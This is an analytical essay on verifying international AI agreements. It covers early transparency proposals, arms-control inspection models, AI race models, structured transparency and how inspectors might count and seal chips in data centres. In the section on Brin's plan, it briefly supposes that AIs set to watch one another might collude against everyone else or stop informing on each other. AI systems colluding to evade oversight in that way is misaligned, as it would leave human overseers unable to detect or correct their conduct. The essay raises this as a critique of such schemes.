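*Unbounding the Future* (1991), which Drexler wrote with Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, returns to both subjects. In its twelfth chapter, titled *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* in the Foresight Institute's text, they hope that fear of a nanotechnology arms race will push countries towards "intimate mutual inspection in the form of joint research programs". At the end of the chapter, they observe that cheap manufacturing will make surveillance cheap and that "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched". Brin made almost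 exactly the same complaint in *Wired* five years later. But they wanted to limit surveillance, and Brin thought such limits would restrain only the weak.

They also assumed that somebody would eventually escape any system of regulation and arms control. The rules were mainly meant to allow time to prepare defences. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the option of a similar delay.

The closest early match to an AI treaty is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft conference paper from about 1997 by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. The paper contains the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which Gubrud is often credited with using first. Gubrud argued that such AI could cause the same instability as assemblers even if nobody ever built an assembler, because a fully automated industry can reproduce itself.

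Gubrud thought critics were too quick to call a ban unverifiable. He most feared weapons built in large numbers, and others can check a promise not to build them or the factories for them. He proposed "voluntary transparency", in which countries let their treaty partners keep agreed monitoring equipment on their territory. Counting chips follows the same logic, because inspectors can see the industrial plant needed to exploit an idea on a large scale even if they can't see the idea itself.

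The monitoring had to be in place early. Gubrud supposed that assemblers might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, so a country that fell one generation behind would be outnumbered two to one. At that rate, a country an hour behind would be outnumbered sixteen to one. He also expected countries to abandon a weak agreement as soon as a serious crisis began. He noted that the only natural supporters of arms control are people frightened of war, and they are fewest in quiet times, when an agreement would be easiest to reach.

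Gubrud cites Drexler and writes of treaty partners, intrusive inspections and concessions of sovereignty, all standard terms in arms control. His proposal does not depend on Brin's argument about citizens and police.

### Bostrom's monitored monitors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to Brin's subject in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he asks what it would take to survive an invention that let almost anyone destroy a city. One possibility is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review whatever it flags. Both AI and human overseers would monitor the officers to prevent abuse. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests sending an anonymised feed to a hundred random citizens and letting the authorities see the original only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating.

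The jury of citizens is an interesting safeguard, but its members watch another citizen, and nobody wearing a tag can watch the officers. The scheme is Brin's first city with an inspectorate added, and Bostrom does not claim that it would be desirable overall. His reference list includes *Engines of Creation* but nothing by Brin. He may still have read Brin's well-known book, but he evidently did not need it for the argument.

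Bostrom also treats surveillance of individuals and agreements between states as largely separate problems. He thinks better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but finds it equally plausible that stronger control at home would make conflict between states worse. He imagines a world authority that enforces arms control on states by ordering them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspecting as intrusively as necessary.

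The best case for descent from the Foresight circle is Drexler himself. He co-wrote the 2020 paper on structured transparency, the design of information flows that answer an agreed question and reveal little else. Drexler, in *Security without Dystopia*, recommends the approach for relations between hostile states. He is a shared author, so the connection is real, but it goes back to 1986 and bypasses Brin. His precedents are American and Soviet: surveillance flights over each other's military sites, inspections of missile facilities, and silos opened to satellites. (The treaty allowing the flights dates from 1992, just after the Soviet Union dissolved, so it was Russia that signed.)

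### Brin's plan for AI

Brin wants many separate AIs rather than a treaty. Each would have its own identity, so that somebody can hold it accountable. He set out this proposal in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he complains that almost everyone pictures AI as a corporate slave, a spreading blob or a single all-powerful Skynet.

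The scheme has three steps. The most capable AIs first need incentives to become distinct individuals, since a blob can't compete with itself. They then earn rewards, such as memory and processor space, for exposing one another's faults. Finally, those that grow more capable and behave well may reproduce by splitting into smaller entities, so that no single one dominates. Brin admits the third step could be tricky. When a reader objected that this might cause an arms race and would need "rules and referees", he agreed entirely. By 2026 he was calling for a compulsory digital licence for every AI agent, according to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026).

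Brin is repeating his old reply to Schneier about setting elites against one another, except that the elites are now machines. The Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, an undated post, quotes Brin on the idea but notes that it was not new, crediting the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book of the same name. Drexler had written even earlier, in 1986, that people would use intelligent machines to "check and balance one another".

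The post also reproduces an objection from the writer Michael Anissimov, that an AI may not care about belonging to a society at all. The reply is that it need not care, because civilisation's benefits are so great that joining is the only rational choice. That conclusion seems hasty, because a group of AIs might do better still by colluding against everyone else. Brin (2026) partly recognises this problem in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, where he expects AIs to have trouble staying separate enough to compete sincerely.

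Treaty inspectors check whether a state or company has stayed within a limit on development. In Brin's scheme, AIs look for misconduct by other AIs, and he sets no limit on how capable any of them may become. A treaty could fail because governments cheat, while Brin's scheme could fail because the AIs stop informing on each other, even if no government cheats. The two also conflict to some extent, since Brin wants a variety of powerful AIs and a treaty might delay them.

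Brin does not think he has had much influence. In the same post he complains that not one of the "mavens rushing us into this new era" has considered his method, and that when he explains it to them they nod, say "interesting" and go back to what they were doing. He may be biased because he feels ignored, and he was complaining about AI developers, not treaty designers. Still, he readily promotes his ideas, and it would be odd for him to overlook a whole field built on one of them.

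### Why Brin doubts a pause

In his self-published book *AIlien Minds*, Brin (2026) is sceptical of a moratorium on AI research. He explains why in an excerpt in Metro Silicon Valley, *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*. He knows of one scientific moratorium that worked, in the mid-1970s, when nearly all the major genetic engineering laboratories paused some of their experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety procedures. He thinks the pause succeeded because the important players were few, known, and "transparent and mature", and because their governments went along with it.

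He finds none of those conditions in AI. Too many people, he says, expect trillions in profit or a chance to rule a new world, and some are working in secret laboratories in the Himalayas, Siberia or the Gobi. He believes a forced pause would drive talent to such places, much as McCarthyism drove the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen from America to China. The comparison is loose, because American officials accused Qian personally of being a communist, whereas a pause would apply to a whole industry.

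Brin treats the Asilomar conditions as things a field either has or lacks, but verification is meant to create two of them. Tracking chips would help identify the players, and inspection would make them more transparent. The number of players also depends on what the agreement covers. Brin worries about Wall Street trading firms, but few organisations of any kind can assemble the computing for the largest training runs, so an agreement limited to those runs would cover few players.

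Secret laboratories are the harder problem. Brin, who answered the evasion objection in 1996 by pointing to talkative subordinates, now raises it himself. He does not mention his earlier reply, although a secret laboratory in the Gobi would also need engineers, who might talk.

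## How much rivals must reveal to trust each other

A government could prove that it had no secret laboratory by letting its rivals search everywhere, including every data centre, army base and ministry. No government would agree to that, because the searchers would also learn a great deal about other things. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons.

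### A minimum and a maximum

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by limiting their arms together, yet they rarely do. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can dispel its rival's fear by letting inspectors in.

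In the model, state B can arm and state A wants to stop it. (An appendix extends the results to two states that can both arm.) In each round, A either offers B a settlement or takes some costly action against it, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to start arming. A then receives evidence, which is more likely to reveal any arming if B has admitted monitors. But monitors also see things they weren't sent to look for, and this information improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race.

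A deal therefore requires monitoring good enough that B expects A to catch any cheating early, which sets a minimum level of openness. But B must not reveal so much that A would rather attack the weaknesses its inspectors have just found than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. Any level in between will work. If the minimum is above the maximum, the two states can't make a deal, although both would be better off with one. Sometimes A can monitor B well enough with satellites and spies alone, and the two can then make a deal without inspectors.

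Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave A no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however fast B could arm and however slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, cheating would leave both states where they would have been without a deal, so they may as well sign and save the money. In this model, distrust prevents an agreement only when there are also other secrets worth protecting. The proof depends on full access making detection certain, which is a safer assumption for missiles than for software.

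### An invented example

Suppose a state gains 40 by cheating undetected, loses 100 if caught, and gets 0 for complying. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 40(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 40 − 140*p*. That is negative once *p* exceeds 2/7, about 29%, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would probably miss it. If each visit had an independent 10% chance of finding a breach, four visits would be enough.

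Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to the state, not counting the secrets it would give away, and the state would lose 15 from the disclosure needed for 29% detection. Signing would leave it 5 worse off, so it refuses, even if it never meant to cheat. If better tools reduce the loss from disclosure to 5, signing leaves it 5 better off, so it signs.

Harsher penalties would also let the state disclose less. If the penalty for detected cheating were 300, the necessary chance of detection would fall to about 12%, provided the state believed the penalty would be imposed.

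The example is simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model because it treats exposure as a fixed loss to the watched state. Coe and Vaynman are concerned with how the watcher will be tempted to use what it learns. The watcher can promise not to exploit the information, but the watched state has little reason to believe it.

### Secrets the inspectors did not come for

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, so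 he had good reason to worry about what inspectors would pass on. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons. In this case, the presumption of a breach that Baker and colleagues describe was disastrously wrong.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could count it. An aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so inspectors would have had to go inside to check it. Britain resisted such inspections because they could have revealed that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortages, it might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

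A large data centre is like the battleship because it is big, slow to build and visible from above. Its use is more like that of the aircraft factory, because the same hall can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. Limiting the number of large data centres might therefore take few inspectors, but limiting their use requires inspectors or monitoring equipment inside. The building also holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training methods, customers' data and perhaps military work. A laboratory that had fallen behind might be as anxious to hide that as the Admiralty was.

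Joint safety research has a similar problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of estimating how much damage AI hacking could do to a country's digital infrastructure, which may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

The INF Treaty, the 1987 American-Soviet agreement on intermediate-range missiles, is a more hopeful precedent. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they could not accept this themselves because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories. They later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged the arrangement good enough.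 The sensor was only part of the reason the two sides agreed, since Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military objected to inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect the country.

Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the races were important, but not that the trade-off caused that spending. States must also want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts that willingness before verification, and found no such willingness among the rivals it discussed. Vaynman has since studied domestic politics. Her 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

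### When knowing more makes a race worse

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger of openness is that one side will exploit it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, suggest that openness could endanger everyone. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (reckless) and 1 (fully careful). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

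A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

How careful the teams are depends on what they know. If they don't know any team's capability, including their own, each weighs the slightly better chance of winning that comes from taking less care against the extra risk of disaster if it wins. With two teams, these balance at a safety level of *µ*/2*e*, capped at 1. A team that knows only its own capability is careful if it is strong and takes risks if it is weak, so the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak.

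When all teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader who is only 0.1 ahead therefore runs a 90% risk of disaster. Any more caution would let the other team overtake it by abandoning safety altogether.

For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | High enmity, capability matters a lot (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | Lower enmity, capability matters less (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5) |
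|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but in the right-hand column, teams that know about each other are safer than teams that know only about themselves. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger rises with knowledge is therefore too sweeping. Complete ignorance is also no longer possible. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably write that nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead to it, but developers now have a good idea of what their own models can do.

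Their result also relies on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model through a parameter *m*, called decisiveness, which sets how reliably a lead turns into victory. In the paper's main simulation, which has high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. At that value, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races public knowledge was safer, because rivals who learned they were far apart competed less, which outweighed the corner-cutting by those who learned they were close.

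Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the first effect with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. Sputnik's public success, by contrast, revealed how close the two countries were and set off the Space Race. These stories fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence for it. The researchers also associate high decisiveness with the final stages of a race, which makes their findings less reassuring as AI advances.

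Real people may also react worse to falling behind than the models predict. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that knows it is far behind often gives up racing and develops safely. The result in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is less comforting. It comes from an experiment in which people chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The players weighed a different kind of risk from the one in the models, where a disaster hurts everybody.

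### Seeing capability and seeing compliance

In both models, the competitors choose their safety levels once and can't make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if agreements were possible, states could also use information to make their own behaviour depend on what others did.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They may be able to keep pace with safety research without a treaty, because each knows that if it raced ahead, the other would race too.

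Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, when the other releases a new model. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and the delay is six months, a firm that starts racing gains a lead of three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. When the risk of disaster is in a middle range, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. When the risk is very low, they cannot sustain it even with a short delay, and when it is high, they can sustain it even with a long one. Visibility never guarantees restraint in this model, because both firms racing is an equilibrium whatever the delay.

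Seeing a rival's capability is harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model because a team then learns how much safety it must sacrifice to win, but it is useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because it reveals that a rival has stopped holding back. A treaty might reveal whether a rival has kept the rule without revealing how good its models are. A cap on the operations in a training run comes fairly close to doing this. A limit on pretraining loss, like the one Pachocki proposed, is harder to check this way because loss measures capability, although a check that returned only "pass" or "fail" would reveal much less than the loss figure.

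Confirming compliance can still reveal something about capability to rivals. If two developers have both stayed at a common limit, each can guess that the other is close behind. If the agreement then collapsed, they would start racing from roughly the position that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous.

### Answering one question and no others

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes structured transparency, a term Drexler coined, as a way to enforce rules about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show a guard that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. The sensor in the missile treaty worked in much the same way.

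Suppose a state has to prove the claim "this cluster only ran an approved model", where a cluster is a group of linked chips. It could hand over the model's weights and the cluster's activity logs, but this would run into several problems:

- **Copying.** Once a rival has the weights, no technical barrier stops it from keeping them, using them or passing them on.
- **Bundling.** Logs that identify the model may also reveal who used it, when and how efficiently. The state can't simply cut those parts out, just as a customer can't prove their age in a bar with a date of birth snipped from a driving licence.
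- **Editing.** The operator could alter the logs before sending them. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) adds this problem to the three that Trask and colleagues identify.
- **Recursive oversight.** A neutral inspector could read everything and report only the answer, but would then know more than either rival, and somebody would have to watch the inspector.

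A digital check might avoid most of this. When the parties approve a model, they record its fingerprint, a short number computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. The cluster logs the fingerprint of every model it loads. A program compares the log with the approved list and outputs yes or no. Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components, each corresponding to a condition this check must meet.

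*Input privacy* means that the program can process the logs without the rival being able to read them. Some cryptographic methods do this by computing on encrypted data. *Output privacy* means that the rival can't infer other secrets from the program's answers. One answer a month reveals little, but an answer every minute for every rack of chips might reveal the cluster's working pattern, so the parties would have to agree on how often anyone could ask.

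*Input verification* establishes that the logs are genuine. This is the hardest part because the word "only" in the claim requires the logs to cover every chip. If a cluster has 10,000 chips and the logs cover 9,000, the program can correctly output "yes" while the other 1,000 run something forbidden. Devices attached to the chips might produce trustworthy logs, but somebody still has to verify that every chip has a device.

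*Output verification* establishes that the cluster ran the agreed program rather than one that always answers yes. *Flow governance* determines who can change the program, the approved list or the question. Trask and colleagues compare flow governance to a safe-deposit box that needs several keys. If each side held a key, neither could secretly change the question to "which customers used the model?"

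Even a reliable fingerprint match would not prove that the approved model was safe. A match could also be a nuisance to obtain, because any update to the weights changes the fingerprint. A company that updated its model every week would need weekly approval or a rule about permitted changes.

In the invented example, this might reduce the cost of disclosure from 15 to 5 while keeping the chance of detection above 29%. It is unclear whether the tools are good enough. Trask and colleagues wrote in 2020 that one leading way of computing on encrypted data needed heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, and that the field lacked general-purpose software. They also thought that nobody could fully solve the copy problem.

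Their detailed examples are scientific research, smart electricity meters and credit scores, which are much friendlier settings than a treaty between rivals. They think the meters probably don't need their inputs verified, because nobody has a reason to falsify the data. A state that wanted to break an AI agreement would have a strong reason to falsify its logs, and far more resources for doing so than an electricity customer has.

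### How this differs from Brin's openness

Brin wanted the public to watch the powerful at work, partly so that people could notice wrongs nobody had thought to ask about. In his police station example, a structured transparency system might report whether an officer had hit a prisoner but show nobody the video. It would miss an officer taking a bribe unless somebody had thought to ask about bribery. Brin also counted on leaks, which a structured system is supposed to prevent. Structured transparency is closer to Finney's idea of privacy as control.

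A rival is much more likely to accept a narrow check, but such a check gives a lot of power to whoever writes the questions. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a system can control information perfectly and still serve bad ends, so people should ask whom the arrangement is ideal for. For example, a cluster could pass its check every month while its approved model was breaking into other companies' computers.

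## Inspection of data centres by rival states

Most tools for answering one narrow question about a data centre are still in development, but inspectors are available now, and hostile states have admitted them before.

### What inspectors did under earlier treaties

For thirteen years after the INF Treaty took effect in 1988, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, use this as their example of two nuclear powers institutionalizing mutual surveillance. Each side also inspected the other's missile bases at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first. Together they destroyed 2,692 missiles, each side watching the other destroy its share.

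Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, but the treaty stayed in force. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it relied on its own intelligence. Russia denied the charge, and neither side still had the right to inspect the other's sites. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons also used mutual inspection. The last of them, New START, allowed the United States and Russia up to eighteen inspections each per year. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers, each with its own identifying number, and the inspectors chose which missile to check. The hosts covered the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them in March 2020, and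 the inspections never resumed.

Rivals have also tested a method together before relying on it. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Americans and Soviets could not agree on how to measure the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country set off a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from the other country measured the explosion on site. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty then entered into force.

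International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors answer to the agency, not to a rival government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the agency's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. But the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection. They include the United States and China, the two countries whose data centres matter most, so neither has ever had to accept the inspections that most other states accept.

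Rival states have accepted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about a hundred inspectors and makes routine visits to declared sites. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host cannot refuse. Under the convention's rules on managed access, however, the host may cover equipment, remove papers, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a random choice of rooms, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in some other way. It must let the inspectors through the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

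That delay would matter a good deal for AI, because an operator could stop a training run and erase its records within minutes. Secretly removing thousands of chips in four and a half days would be much harder.

| Arrangement | Who inspects? | What the inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Each side inspects the other | Watch factory gates, visit bases, witness the destruction of missiles |
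| New START | Each side inspects the other | Up to 18 visits a year to check declared weapons |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Each side measures the other's test | One nuclear explosion in each country |
| IAEA safeguards | A third body | Check declared nuclear material, with cameras and seals between visits |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A third body | Routine visits, plus challenge inspections that no member has yet demanded |

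### Rival inspectors or an international body?

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that the parties to two-party treaties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms. In treaties with more members, the parties did so in only 53% of mechanisms, and an international body handled verification in the rest. The team worked from a database of 99 mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015, at a two-day event that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held in April 2026 for arms-control professionals, researchers and students.

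The two Uppsala teams draw slightly different lessons for AI. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing laboratories through two-party arrangements and prepare for an international inspectorate later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new body designed for the purpose because they think two-party exchanges will not be enough.

Precedent supports either mutual inspection or inspection by a single international body, depending on who signs. The United States and China could inspect each other, as the Americans and Soviets did. If ten states all had data centres worth inspecting, mutual inspection would involve ninety pairings of inspector and host, while a single body would have only ten hosts to inspect. An international body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Chennery and colleagues support this point by noting that international bodies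 run 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the data, but only about a fifth of all the mechanisms. Thirteen is a small sample, and the data record what treaties allow, so they include challenge procedures even if nobody has used them.

An international body would also have trouble hiring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years, which makes hiring harder. A technician can count chips, but judging whether a training log is plausible requires someone who knows a lot about training, and such people would be harder to recruit because the companies under inspection also want to hire them.

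### Declaring and counting the chips

MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of a report by the institute's own Scher and Thiergart, suggests modelling the report's low-tech check on START. Inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and audit security. Such an inspection might go as follows at a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 AI chips.

The host state first declares the site's location, its owner, and the number and type of its chips, preferably with serial numbers. It updates the register whenever chips arrive, leave or change hands. The state has to declare fairly small sites too. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together.

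*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) bases a similar declaration on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. Its "Hardware Inventory Report" would cover AI chips, processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. The report would go privately to a verification body, because developers may be more willing to report information their competitors cannot read.

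Krawec rates the feasibility of this report as low, while Scher and Thiergart rate that of a chip register as high and think it would take less than a year. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement and ask whether the method would work, whereas Krawec asks what could happen soon. No international body yet has the power to demand such a list. Krawec gives her high rating to a public database of news reports, company announcements, patents and shipping records, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. The database would be useful for checking a declaration but could not replace it.

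A register would also have to include the millions of AI chips that already exist, which Scher and Thiergart note nobody has tracked centrally. New chips would be easier to track because fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could monitor the gates of those plants, much as American inspectors did at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. Inspections would have to include Chinese plants, since China is building up its own chip industry.

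Inspectors then make a baseline visit to check that the initial declaration was accurate. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet teams made their baseline visits within sixty days in the summer of 1988. At a data centre, inspectors would compare the building with its floor plan, note every exit and locate the chips. The host would suspect that some inspectors were spies, so it would want managed access, with screens covered and visitors' phones left at the door.

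Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check a random sample of the 10,000 chips instead of all of them. If 100 chips are missing, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 500 are missing, a sample of about 60 gives the same chance. The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, as they did under New START, or the host will show them only full racks.

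A cheating state could collect 10,000 chips by taking 1% of the chips from each of a hundred such sites. At the speed per chip assumed in the earlier example of compute accounting, these could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months. But a sample of 30 chips at any one site would reveal missing chips about a quarter of the time, so inspectors who visited all hundred sites would almost certainly find losses at several.

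### Checking for tampering and keeping watch

The host could replace a registered chip with a cheap or broken one that carries a copied label, and use the real one elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore need to open some servers, compare the parts with reference samples and run a short test to check that each chip performs as it should. The host will dislike this because it takes expensive machines out of service.

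Some chips can also identify themselves with a secret digital key. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough to stop a determined state from extracting one and using it to pass off another chip as the original. For now, a physical examination is probably more convincing than anything the chip reports about itself.

Before leaving, the inspectors put seals on the cabinets and on any other openings through which someone could remove a chip, and they set up cameras facing the racks and exits. A seal shows if someone has opened a cabinet but doesn't prevent them from doing so. The cameras need to show the hardware but not the screens, and both sides need to trust the recordings. IAEA inspectors already use cameras and seals in this way at nuclear sites.

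How soon inspectors must return depends on how quickly the host could complete a forbidden training run. Suppose the host removed all 10,000 chips the day after a visit and used them elsewhere. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 289 days, so inspectors who came every three months would discover the loss before the run was a third complete. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take only 29 days and would finish two months before they arrived. If the limit on operations is low, verification therefore relies mostly on cameras and seals, and the visits mainly confirm that nobody has interfered with them.

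On each return visit, the inspectors also update the count. If the site began with 10,000 chips, received 800 and retired 150, it should now have 10,650. Krawec describes how the IAEA does similar accounting for nuclear material, comparing what a state has reported with what inspectors measure. Chips are easier to account for because they can be counted exactly, whereas a plant that processes uranium in bulk can blame a small discrepancy on measurement error.

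### When the count is wrong

Suppose the inspectors check 300 chips and find four empty slots. The host says that the chips failed and went back to the manufacturer. This is plausible, since chips often fail in large data centres. The inspectors ask for the shipping records and check the serial numbers with the manufacturer. If everything matches, they correct the register and close the matter, although they may complain that the host should have reported the returns.

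If the records do not match, the inspectors would normally record their findings and the host's explanation, and leave the dispute to their governments. New START had a joint commission that met in private to discuss such questions. A similar commission for AI might ask for a second visit, a full count or interviews with the technicians. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. These methods are well suited to cases of missing chips, because someone must have removed the chips and could report it.

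Inspections cannot force a settlement when they uncover a discrepancy. In 1992 the IAEA found that its samples of North Korean plutonium did not fit the country's account of how much it had produced. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had done their job well, but they could not make North Korea open the sites, so other governments had to decide how to respond.

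An AI treaty should settle in advance how many missing chips count as a breach and how long the host has to explain them. Four chips are useless for a large training run, but four missing from a sample of 300 are more worrying because they suggest that about 130 are missing from the whole site.

### How far access can replace technology

Everything in this walk-through could be done with existing equipment, which is why Scher and Thiergart claim that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. The alternative for locating chips is a secure device that reports each chip's position remotely. They think this device is at least two years away, but inspectors who can enter the building do not need it.

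The claim is much less persuasive when applied to what the chips are doing. All 10,000 chips could be in their cabinets, with every seal intact, and still be training a forbidden model. The inspectors at Votkinsk did not have this problem, because a banned missile had to leave the factory in a truck, whereas a forbidden model can leave a data centre through a cable or stay there. Harack and colleagues therefore judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, though they expect such rules to become verifiable within a few years. They rate agreements to pool resources for a shared international goal as already verifiable.

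The forecast is more robust than it first appears because its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that methods improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. One suggestion for making inspection easier is to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible. A government would object less to inspectors in a data centre on an industrial estate than in one on an air base.

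Physical access can show how chips are being used only when they are switched off. Inspectors can disconnect a cabinet, seal it and be confident that its chips will do nothing until the next visit. The calculation is the same as for compute accounting. Keeping a little over a fifth of the chips sealed all year would rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations at the invented site alone, whatever the other chips were doing. Ruling out a run of 10²⁵ would mean sealing about 92% of them, leaving the owner about 8% to use.

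Seals therefore work well for verifying a halt, when most of the chips stop anyway, but they are a very expensive way to verify a low ceiling at a site that keeps serving customers. To verify such a ceiling, inspectors need trustworthy records of what the chips did, which requires some of the technology that access was supposed to replace.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

A state that suspects another of cheating may prefer not to accuse it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that formal challenge inspections go unused when the suspect has a powerful patron. They propose that unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

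Continuous monitoring is the plan's main layer. A "Global AI Monitoring Network" would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, and any information operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked unusual or a member requested it. The closest precedent is the network of 337 facilities for detecting nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

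The proposals also suggest that an AI treaty protect satellites and other national technical means. The Uppsala data contain ten clauses that forbid interference with such means and seven that forbid concealment, all in two-party treaties. Putting such clauses in a treaty with many members would be new.

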